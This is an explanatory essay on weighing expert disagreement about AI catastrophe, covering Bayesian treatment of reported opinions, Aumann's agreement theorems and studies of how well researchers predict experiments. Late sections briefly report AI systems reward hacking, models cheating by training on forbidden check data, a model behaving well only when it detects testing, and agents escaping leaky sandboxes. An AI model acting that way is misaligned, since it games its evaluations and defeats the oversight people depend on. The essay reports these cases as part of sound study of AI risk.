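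Suppose 90% of such engineers would feel convinced if a catastrophe were coming, and 60% would feel convinced even if it weren't, perhaps because worried people seek out these jobs and then work alongside other worried people. These percentages are invented to show how large the difference can be. The report has a ratio of 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so a listener who began at 1% should move to only about 1.5%. For the ratio to reach 25, no more than 3.6% of these engineers could feel convinced if no catastrophe were coming. Feldman is right that evidence of evidence is evidence, but it may be much weaker than the original evidence.

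Several weak reports can together be strong evidence if they are independent. Eight independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 26. But if eight engineers have seen the same internal results and discussed them with each other, their reports are not independent, and together may be little stronger as evidence than a single report.

People who can't share their evidence can still make their reports more useful by describing how their opinion has changed, as Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest. An engineer who says she used to put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and now puts it at 20% tells her listener that something multiplied her odds by about 25. If she has been at 20% since she first heard of the subject, her years in the lab may have taught her nothing relevant to it.

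Listeners can also allow for a speaker's habits. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a basketball fan who is known to be too optimistic about his team. His friend might treat his 60% as no evidence about the team's chances, and count only a higher figure in its favour. In the same way, someone who thinks AI safety researchers would say 10% whatever the facts should multiply her odds of catastrophe by 2.25 when one of them reports 20%.

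This difference between held and reported evidence could explain why long discussions change so little. Suppose a concerned researcher at 20% counts her own evidence at full strength and treats a sceptic's opinion as a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against catastrophe. She drops to about 14%. If the sceptic reasons in the same way, he rises from 0.12% to 0.18%. They still differ by a factor of nearly 80. Their arithmetic is correct, so any mistake is in counting their own evidence at full strength.

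### How often such convictions are right

The engineer gives her evidence a ratio of 25 because it seems that strong to her. But she can ask, as her listener does, whether she would feel this way even if no catastrophe were coming. If 60% of people in her position would, then her conviction has a ratio of only 1.5 for her as well, and by itself it supports a probability of about 1.5% rather than 20%.

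*On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) examines whether people should treat their own beliefs like the readings of an instrument that is right some of the time. Someone who does so seems to face a demand very close to Christensen's Independence, although the paper also gives probabilistic reasons to think this predicament may be less bad than it seems.

The engineer could object that she has the evidence itself, not just a feeling about it. As with the detectives' files, this helps only if she can tell how strong the evidence is, as she could with a confidential test whose false alarm rate she knows. (Nobody knows such a rate for the further judgement needed to get from one dangerous model to a catastrophe by 2100.) If she has only a hunch, her estimate of 25 comes from the judgement that is in doubt. Philosophers discuss a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to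 reach Hawaii, then learns that her altitude puts her at high risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Her calculation may be correct, but she would be reckless to rely on it.

A good record of predicting common events does not justify the same confidence about a rare one, even if the skill carries over completely. Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that the view that people should be as confident as their expected reliability, so that someone who is right 80% of the time should be 80% confident, commits the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how probable the claim was beforehand. Suppose that the engineer's hunches catch 80% of real problems and raise a false alarm in 20% of the cases where nothing is wrong, so that a hunch is four times as likely when there is a problem as when there isn't. If half of all training runs fail, a hunch that this one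 will fail should leave her 80% confident. If she starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe, an equally reliable hunch should raise it to only about 4%.

If she began at 1%, staying at 20% is justified only if convictions like hers are about 25 times more common when the danger is real than when it isn't, and she needs a reason to believe this that doesn't come from the conviction itself. Her evidence must also not already be included in the prior. Finally, she needs grounds for thinking that the sceptics would be almost as confident as they are now if the danger were real. If their opinion could be taken at face value and rested on independent evidence, she would have to come down to 2.9%.

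The sceptics must meet the same conditions to stay at 0.12%. From a prior of 1% they need a ratio of 8.4, which is lower than the engineer needs. From 5% they need 44, while the concerned need less than 5. The side with the more startling conclusion therefore does not always need the stronger evidence.

### The objection to exact numbers

This arithmetic treats 20% and 0.12% as precise. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects that probability is a good tool for randomness, whereas most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. He imagines a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible sides, one might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so a single figure of 1/3 doesn't show that the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 2/3.

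Lohn proposes dividing an opinion into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. He applies this to the two camps, using figures of 25% for the concerned and 0.1% for the sceptics. Both could assign 0.0005 to certainty in catastrophe. The sceptics would then put 0.4995 on no catastrophe and 0.5 on ignorance, while the concerned would put 0.0015 on no catastrophe and 0.998 on ignorance. The concerned would therefore see a much weaker case against catastrophe and admit to knowing much less, but they would have no secret reason to expect it.

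This is a good warning against reading the factor of 208 as a measurement of hidden evidence. But Lohn's method also depends on a prior. He combines two independent experts at 15% and 20% who claim no ignorance, and gets 4.2%, which is what the pooling formula gives with a prior of 50%. With a prior of 1%, the same two opinions would combine to about 81%, since both experts would have found strong evidence for catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining opinions can give strange and varied results, and that his categories are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

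Someone who distrusts exact figures can use ranges instead. Suppose that, as before, 90% of engineers would feel convinced if the danger were real, but that anywhere from 10% to 80% would feel convinced if it were not. The engineer's report then multiplies the odds of danger by between 1.1 and 9, and a listener who began at 1% should move to between 1.1% and 8%. Even 8% is less than half of the engineer's own 20%.

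## Agreement theorems: why exchanging opinions should be enough

People who worry about AI catastrophe and those who doubt it have been hearing each other's opinions for years. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing, even if neither reveals any evidence. If AI experts met his conditions, they could settle their disagreements by exchanging probabilities, and an engineer would not need to explain her hunch or break her confidentiality agreement. The dispute has lasted so long that at least one condition almost certainly fails, and whether anyone is justified in keeping their view depends partly on which one.

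### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start with a common prior and then receive different evidence. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses an old puzzle to show how this differs from both people merely knowing the fact. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Neither does, but when she asks again, both do. Each reasons that if their own forehead were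 clean, the other child would have seen this and answered yes the first time. The announcement itself taught the children nothing about the mud, but it turned a fact they both knew into common knowledge.

The proof of the theorem uses the idea of an information partition. List every way the world might be, and call each one a state. A person's evidence sorts the states into groups, so that she can tell which group the true state is in but not which member of the group it is. Now suppose that Alice's probability p for an event and Bob's probability q are common knowledge, and take the smallest set of states that they commonly know to contain the true one. This set consists of whole groups from Alice's partition. In each of these groups her probability must be p, because otherwise p would not be common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* expresses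 this as an equation for each group:

probability of the event and the group together = p × probability of the group

Adding up these equations shows that the event has probability p within the whole set. The set is also made up of whole groups from Bob's partition, so adding up his equations shows that the event has probability q within the same set. Under a common prior the event can have only one probability within the set, so p and q are equal.

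This proof doesn't depend on what the evidence is or whether anyone can put it into words. Aaronson points out that neither person needs any idea of what the other's estimate is based on. If van Inwagen's insight into free will was evidence, Lewis could have allowed for it simply by learning how confident it made van Inwagen.

### How an opinion carries evidence

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with a common prior and finite partitions can reach agreement just by stating their probabilities in turn, each revising after hearing the other. They will agree after a finite number of steps. In one example, there are nine equally likely states, and the two people state their probabilities that the true state is 3 or 4.

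| | Groups of states | Probability of the event in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5, 6 / 7, 8, 9 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Bob | 1, 2, 3, 4 / 5, 6, 7, 8 / 9 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Alice says 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the state is not 7, 8 or 9. Bob says 1/2, which also rules out 5 and 6, because he would have said 0 in either state. If the state were 4, Bob's answer would have eliminated the rest of Alice's group, so she would now know the state and say 1. Instead she says 1/3 again, so Bob rules out 4. That leaves him with 1, 2 and 3, and he says 1/3 too.

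Alice gave the same answer twice, but Bob learned something only the second time. Each could work out the other's answer before they spoke, but Bob could not be sure that Alice knew his. For all he knew, the state was 4, in which case she would have thought it might be 5 or 6, where he would say 0. So two people knowing each other's opinions is not enough for Aumann's theorem to apply.

Alice also held firm throughout, and she was right to, because Bob had no information that would have changed her mind. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) defines an expert as someone in that position, and shows that an expert may repeat one opinion indefinitely while the other person's opinion changes several times before settling on the expert's. A concerned researcher or a sceptic who never budges could be in Alice's position, but they can't both be, because one would eventually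 have to adopt the other's opinion.

### How long agreement should take

Perhaps experts disagree because they would have to talk for an absurdly long time before they agreed. Aaronson expected to prove something like this and found the opposite. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, he showed that two people with a common prior will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging a number of messages of the order of:

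1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

To have a 90% chance of agreeing to within ten percentage points, two people need about 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. This number doesn't depend on how much either person knows, so an engineer with decades of experience needs no more messages than a beginner. Each message can contain as little as two bits of information.

Aaronson's argument uses the variance of a person's probability across the different evidence they could have received. If Alice and Bob have at least a δ chance of differing by ε or more, then hearing Alice's opinion raises the variance of Bob's by at least δε². A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1/4, and only a limited number of such increases can occur.

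This is less reassuring for a dispute about small probabilities. Two people whose estimates are 10% and 0.12% are already within ten percentage points of each other, although one estimate is more than 80 times the other. Bringing them within a tenth of a percentage point raises the bound from 1,000 messages to ten million. The bound therefore no longer guarantees a short conversation, although it describes the worst case and ideal reasoners might finish much sooner.

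Aaronson also shows that ideal disagreements would look very different from real ones. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. Most people in her place would hope to raise him to 10% or 15%. If both meet the assumptions of Aumann's theorem, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, perhaps ending up at 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. If she expected him to stay well below 90%, she would have to think he had good reasons for a lower figure, and she should already have lowered her own. Rational people should therefore change their opinions unpredictably and often swap sides, as Aaronson has seen mathematicians do when arguing at a blackboard.

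The AI dispute is much more predictable. Anyone can guess which of Hinton and LeCun will give the higher estimate next year, and when the two groups in the adversarial collaboration saw each other's forecasts, they did not converge. Still, one conversation that fails to produce agreement doesn't show that somebody is irrational. In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two people repeat conflicting opinions for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In 2023 they proved that any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational one, unless someone claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. But the 1982 cases need specially designed partitions, and Aaronson's bound implies that very long deadlocks are improbable. When experts across a whole field keep to their own sides for years, that is stronger evidence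 that Aumann's conditions fail.

### Bets between people who disagree

Suppose a concerned researcher thinks some AI disaster has a 20% chance of happening and a sceptic thinks it has a 0.12% chance, and that both would survive it and could settle a bet. She offers him $5 for a ticket that pays her $100 if it happens. She expects to gain $15 on average, and he expects to gain $4.88. Both want the bet, even though whatever one wins the other loses.

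Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that ideal reasoners would never make such a bet. Their theorem covers risk-averse traders who have already made every trade that would benefit them under their prior beliefs. If these traders then receive private information, they still cannot agree on another trade. The sceptic should infer from the buyer's offer that she has seen something that makes the ticket worth more than $5. She should infer from his willingness to sell that he has seen something that makes it worth less, so both should lose interest in the trade.

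People from the two camps have bet against each other on AI all the same, which suggests that they do not read each other's opinions in this way. (Some may bet for fun or to make a point, and the theorem leaves out both motives.)

### Agreement without accuracy

Two people can agree without having used everything they know between them. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Each puts the chance that the coins match at 1/2. This is common knowledge, so they can learn nothing more by exchanging probabilities, yet they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this case with two random bits.

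Something similar could happen with AI. Imagine one engineer knows which of ten equally common operating systems a power grid uses, while another knows which one of the ten a new model can break into. Both put the chance that the model can attack the grid at 10%, and neither learns anything from the other's number.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains why using slightly loaded dice, and the same reasoning applies to coins. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, Alice will put the chance of a match at 51% when she sees heads and 49% when she sees tails. Bob can tell from her answer what she saw, so he knows whether the coins match. But this works only if people state and interpret probabilities exactly. Experts lose this information when they round their estimates to the nearest 5% or 10%, or call them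 gut feelings.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues give a condition under which agreement brings accuracy. Whenever two people could beat a fixed guess by combining their information, at least one of them must be able to beat it alone, if only slightly. The coin example doesn't meet this condition because neither coin is useful without the other. Much evidence about AI probably does meet it. For example, proof that a model can deceive its testers is worrying by itself.

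Aaronson's bound also covers only how soon two people first agree, and they may disagree again as they keep talking. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, studied agents who choose an action together and share the reward. In some cases, the agents agree at once on the best action but gain very little from it. In others, reaching a lasting agreement takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of things each agent might have observed. With a million possible observations, that could mean something like a million rounds, even though either agent could have described its observation in full with 20 bits. So people who can share their evidence should do so, and rely on bare opinions only for the evidence they can't share.

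### Different starting points

The most popular explanation for lasting disagreement is that people do not have a common prior. In a 1995 passage that Lederman quotes in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the economist Stephen Morris argued that a common prior would make public disagreement impossible. Since apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, he concluded, the assumption must leave out something important. The two camps in the AI dispute might have started with different priors. A sceptic could base theirs on the record of past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and a concerned researcher on what has happened to other species since humans appeared.

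The economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen asked where differences in priors come from. As Aaronson retells their argument, suppose two researchers have different priors because they had different teachers. They did not differ before they met those teachers, so what the teachers taught them is just more evidence, and each should take account of the other's. The same goes for friends, childhood and even genes. Cowen and Hanson conclude that a person should treat having been born as herself as one more fact she has learned, and that her prior should allow for having been born as someone else. If she knows that she would have held the opposite opinion with other genes, it is hard to see why she should favour the opinion she has.

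This is a strong argument against defending an opinion by appealing to a different prior. Someone who replies that priors need no justification has no grounds for calling her opponent's prior mistaken. The argument helps much less to settle the dispute, because it does not show which prior the two researchers should share. A mind that did not yet know whose mind it was would have no obvious starting probability for an AI catastrophe.

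People can reach agreement without a common prior, but it may take them far longer. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats getting AI systems to act as humans want as a problem of reaching agreement, and assumes that humans and machines begin with different priors. For two agents and one task, on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages guarantee approximate agreement, where D is the number of possible states. Thirty yes-or-no questions about the future of AI give more than a billion states. Aaronson's bound does not grow with the number of possible states, but this depends on the common prior.

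### Trusting and reading the other side's number

Lederman doubts that different priors are needed to explain public disagreement. Aumann's proof also assumes it is common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on what is true. Lederman constructs examples in which two people share a prior, update it correctly and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but still disagree because one of those facts is not common knowledge.

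The lasting disagreement between the concerned and the sceptics therefore doesn't prove that either side has reasoned badly. It could persist because each side suspects the other of bad reasoning, or suspects that the other suspects them. Each can already suspect the other of being swayed by money or social ties.

Listeners must also believe that people say what they think. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, note that the obstacles to sharing data can also keep people's honest estimates from becoming common knowledge. If lab executives soften their views for the press, as Coxon alleged, one who says 5% in public might privately believe 25%. Confidentiality can also give employees a reason to be vague. Bob worked out part of what Alice knew from her estimate of 1/3, and an employee who reports that her probability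 jumped after a secret test may similarly reveal something about the result. But dishonesty is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap, because it also appears in forecasting studies, where people have less reason to misrepresent their views.

The hardest condition for AI experts to meet is knowing how to interpret each other's numbers. Bob could rule out state 4 only because he knew what Alice would have said in every state. Aaronson accepts that messages are useless if people don't know each other's partitions. To learn from Hinton's estimate in this way, LeCun would need to know what Hinton might have noticed over his career and what probability he would have given after each possible observation. The LessWrong review describes a human getting stuck at this: "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing".

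This makes the theorem much less useful for private evidence. Alice does not have to tell Bob what she has seen, but he has to know in advance everything she might have seen and how she would react to each possibility. That is possible with a confidential test if outsiders know what it measures and how often it gives false alarms. It is much harder with a feel for the technology, because an engineer who cannot describe what she has noticed can hardly describe everything she might have noticed.

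People can usually agree by exchanging opinions when one of them plainly knows more. *Aumann-agreement is common* argues that we constantly adopt other people's beliefs, and gives the example of museum visitors who learn that a man once fell off a raft in mid-ocean. The visitors had no evidence of their own and good reason to think that the museum did. In the AI dispute, neither side is willing to defer to the other in this way.

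### Agreement between people and machines

Computer scientists have recently found conditions that real people and programs are more likely to meet. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than she has seen, but she notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The doctor and the model take turns stating a probability until they agree, and the patient's outcome becomes known later.

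The doctor and the model need a form of calibration, but not a prior or any idea of how the other thinks. Among all the cases in which the doctor has just said 40% and the model replies with 60%, the event must have happened 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for the doctor's replies to the model. If both meet this condition, then over a long enough run of patients they will come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1 ÷ (ε²δ) rounds, which is essentially Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions will also be more accurate than either's first ones.

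This is the best case so far for accepting an opinion in place of evidence that its holder can't express. The doctor never has to explain what she felt under her hand. But she and the model learn how informative their estimates are from a long series of patients with known outcomes, and there is no such series for human extinction.

Experiments with AI systems show that the benefit of exchanging opinions depends heavily on calibration. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models different views of the same maze and let them exchange short messages before choosing a move. In some trials the models named only their preferred move, and in others they gave a probability for each move. Probabilities should carry more information, since two agents may prefer the same move with very different confidence. Yet the models often did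 no better when they simply wrote down their probabilities than when they named a move.

Shi and colleagues discuss language models' tendencies to be overconfident and to drift towards whatever the previous speaker said. They used past cases to learn how each stated probability, together with the message before it, related to the right answer. Passing on corrected probabilities instead of the raw ones consistently improved performance across the models they tested. They also proved, for a simplified task, that a biased report can be as useful as an honest one if the listener knows the bias well enough to reverse it. An engineer who always exaggerates could therefore still inform a sceptic who had seen the outcomes of enough of her earlier forecasts to know how much she exaggerates.

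## Hands-on machine learning skill as evidence

A sceptic can learn from an engineer's hunch without understanding it if he knows how often such hunches are right. People who build AI systems constantly make predictions, mostly about whether an experiment will work, and soon find out if they were correct. Researchers have recently begun to score those predictions, so we can ask how good practitioners' intuitions about the technology are and whether they could extend to predicting catastrophe.

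### What laser builders could not write down

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, but few riders could explain that they do this, and telling a beginner the rule will not keep her upright.

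The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970, and many publications soon described it. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British and five North American laboratories. He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Collins later added that learning from a middleman who had not built one himself was no use.

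Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example of what the documents left out. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw that the builders had made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

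The successful builders did not fully understand their lasers either. One told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how his worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One group found this impossible, but a second filed the electrodes roughly by hand and a third used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The inventors had gone ahead despite assurances that the principle could not work. So people can make a device work while being wrong about why it works, and other experts can be wrong about whether it will work.

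Collins eventually divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, have not noticed that it matters or cannot guess what the learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle, which nobody learns by reading a physicist's equations for balancing one. Collective tacit knowledge is a grasp of how one's society does things, and Collins thinks nobody knows how to put it into words. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book on the subject, describes collective tacit knowledge as located in society and treats laboratory craft as an example. But at least some laboratory craft is relational, since Collins could explain the capacitor in a few sentences once someone had noticed the problem. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) suggested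 that a small addition to experimental reports could help other scientists repeat difficult measurements.

Most of an AI engineer's feel for training runs is probably relational too. She works with code and graphs, so very little of her skill is physical, and the computer has usually recorded whatever prompted her hunches. She might be able to explain them if someone asked the right questions, in which case they would be private only for now.

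### Testing the feel for experiments

Engineers train a model by running it on large amounts of data while a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside it. The biggest training runs take months and cost a lot of money, so engineers must often guess from small experiments and early measurements. Experienced practitioners say they can often tell which ideas will work and when a run is going wrong. They also claim to know how models typically fail and to have a sense of what effect more data and computing power will have.

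Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested the claim about ideas. They asked 25 researchers specialising in language technology to read summaries of two competing methods from a published paper, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and say which had performed better. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, on a topic they knew, spending about nine minutes on each answer. The majority verdict was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 29 right, or 64.4%. Without such training, the leading language models of the time also did no better than chance.

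Taking only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but this selects the experts after seeing their results. The experts' shared sense of what works, if they had one, was also weak. Each sided with the majority 75.1% of the time on average, but five people tossing coins would side with their own majority about 69% of the time.

The test was small and hard. With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and the trained model did much better on the full set of 1,585 pairs, scoring 77%. The experts also had only a written summary, whereas an engineer can look at the data and watch the early results. The study is therefore weak evidence against an engineer's feel for a run in progress. It is stronger evidence about judgements made from a description alone, as all judgements about future AI systems are.

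Later studies have found patterns in research results that a learner can pick up. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on results from public leaderboards. It then picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five leading models how much a proposed change would help or harm a machine learning system. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 82% of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. That share varied widely between tasks, from 94% for detecting toxic comments to only 39% for identifying dog breeds.

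Neither study included human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 24 people who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on tasks much closer to daily practice. Each expert chose experiments one at a time and studied the results, while an AI agent did the programming. Language models attempted the same eight tasks under the same limits, including 40 hours on a single AI chip. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). For GPT-4, released in 2023, the same ratio was only 0.03. The experts therefore have a real skill, which machines have only recently matched.

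Experts also kept an advantage in telling real improvements from noise. The strongest ones first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

Skill at comparing methods does not guarantee skill at broader forecasts. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on advances in eight scientific disciplines. GPT-5.4 could pick the approach behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, but all six models were close to chance when asked whether an advance would happen at all. Human experts may at least know which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) asked specialists in the natural sciences to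 predict the results of experiments. They were right only about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from 5% on questions they had judged infeasible to answer to 80% on those they had judged most feasible. If AI experts are similar, then the fact that Hinton calls estimates of catastrophe a gut feeling and LeCun calls them wild guesses is some reason to give those estimates less weight.

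These results suggest that practitioners have a modest feel for experiments, which is strongest when they can see results as they go. They also suggest that much of this feel is not private, since a program can learn from published results to pick promising ideas, and anyone can see its picks, including a sceptic who has never trained a model.

### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

Psychologists have studied when such a feel deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires surroundings regular enough to offer reliable cues and plenty of practice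 with prompt, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. These signs then went into a training course for new nurses. Similar questioning might draw out an engineer's hunches. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition, and a large study by Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

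Feeling sure of a judgment is a poor guide to whether it reflects real skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his sense of understanding each candidate was as strong as before.

An AI engineer's predictions meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

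| Prediction | Chances to practise | When the answer comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a small experiment will work | Hundreds | Hours or days |
| Whether a very large training run will succeed | A handful in a career | Weeks or months |
| What a much larger model will be able to do | One for each new generation | Months or years |
| Whether AI will cause a catastrophe | None | Perhaps decades, and too late to learn from |

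Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and the systems most likely to cause one do not exist yet. So no engineer, however talented, can have learned which signs precede a catastrophe or which signs mean that all will be well.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks but not others, which they consider normal. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Success at one task can breed unwarranted confidence in another. Financial analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term ones, and can become overconfident about both. An engineer whose small experiments usually turn out as she expected runs a similar risk when she judges whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

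Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Test results could mislead AI engineers in a different way. If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, an engineer who sees years of good results will learn to trust it when she should not. Someone whose job is to provoke models into misbehaving might trust them too little, because she rarely sees how they behave the rest of the time.

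### General facts about trained systems

The best reply on the engineer's behalf is that practice has taught her general facts about how trained systems behave, and these apply to systems nobody has built yet, so she does not need to have seen a catastrophe. For example, a system trained to achieve a high score will often find a way to do so without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Mule and colleagues ran into it when they first tried to train their model by rewarding correct predictions. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the most common form of cheating was training on data reserved for checking the answers, which the rules of every task forbade. An engineer who has seen reward hacking many times has a reason to expect it from more capable systems, and a powerful system that pursued the wrong goal could be very dangerous. A structural engineer can likewise predict that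 a proposed bridge would collapse before anyone builds it.

This reply shows that practical experience can bear on the question, since it supports one step in an argument for danger, the claim that training often produces behaviour its designers did not want. But the structural engineer relies on a theory of loads and materials that has been checked against a great many real structures. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what goals a much more capable system will have or what it will do. The argument also needs further steps, such as the claim that people would fail to notice or correct the behaviour in time, and training runs provide much less evidence about those.

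General facts, such as the existence of reward hacking, are also easy to share. Anyone can read about it, and sceptics in the field have encountered it themselves. It is harder to convey a sense of how stubborn the problem is and whether it will get worse as systems improve. If hands-on practice made people good judges of that, those with the most practice should tend to agree with each other.

A small survey gives no support to the idea that building AI systems makes people see the danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 AI experts and found that the most concerned were slightly less familiar than others with the methods of practical machine learning. The least concerned knew least about AI safety, which is a different kind of expertise. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57 for agreement that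 people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. However, the survey included fewer than 20 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and familiarity with textbook terms is a crude measure of skill.

### Three pioneers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a better test of practical experience because all three have worked on neural networks for decades. Hinton and Bengio are now among the most prominent people warning of disaster. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), published in November, Hinton says that companies are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a web page accompanying a book that predicts superhuman AI would kill everyone, reports that Hinton's independent assessment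 puts the chance of that above 50%. Elsewhere he has put it at 10% to 20%. Bengio's view is clear from the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding his own company, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He gave his reasons at an event in Seoul on 12 October, reported in 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and that developers can adjust language models to keep them from giving dangerous answers. He expects gradual progress, not the sudden arrival of an all-powerful AI. He thinks that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

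The two sides can interpret the same events differently. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their makers' control, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments for testing software). He could be right, but that doesn't settle the argument, because a concerned researcher would still want to know why the agents went through the gaps.

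Suppose long experience with neural networks would leave 70% of experts worried if the danger were real and 30% worried if it were not. Two of the three experts are worried and one is not. The unworried expert cancels out one of the worried ones, and the other worried expert multiplies the odds of danger by 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. A listener who began by putting the chance of danger at 1% should raise it to 2.3%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes the three judged independently. Hinton and Bengio have known each other's work and opinions for decades, so the true effect is probably smaller.

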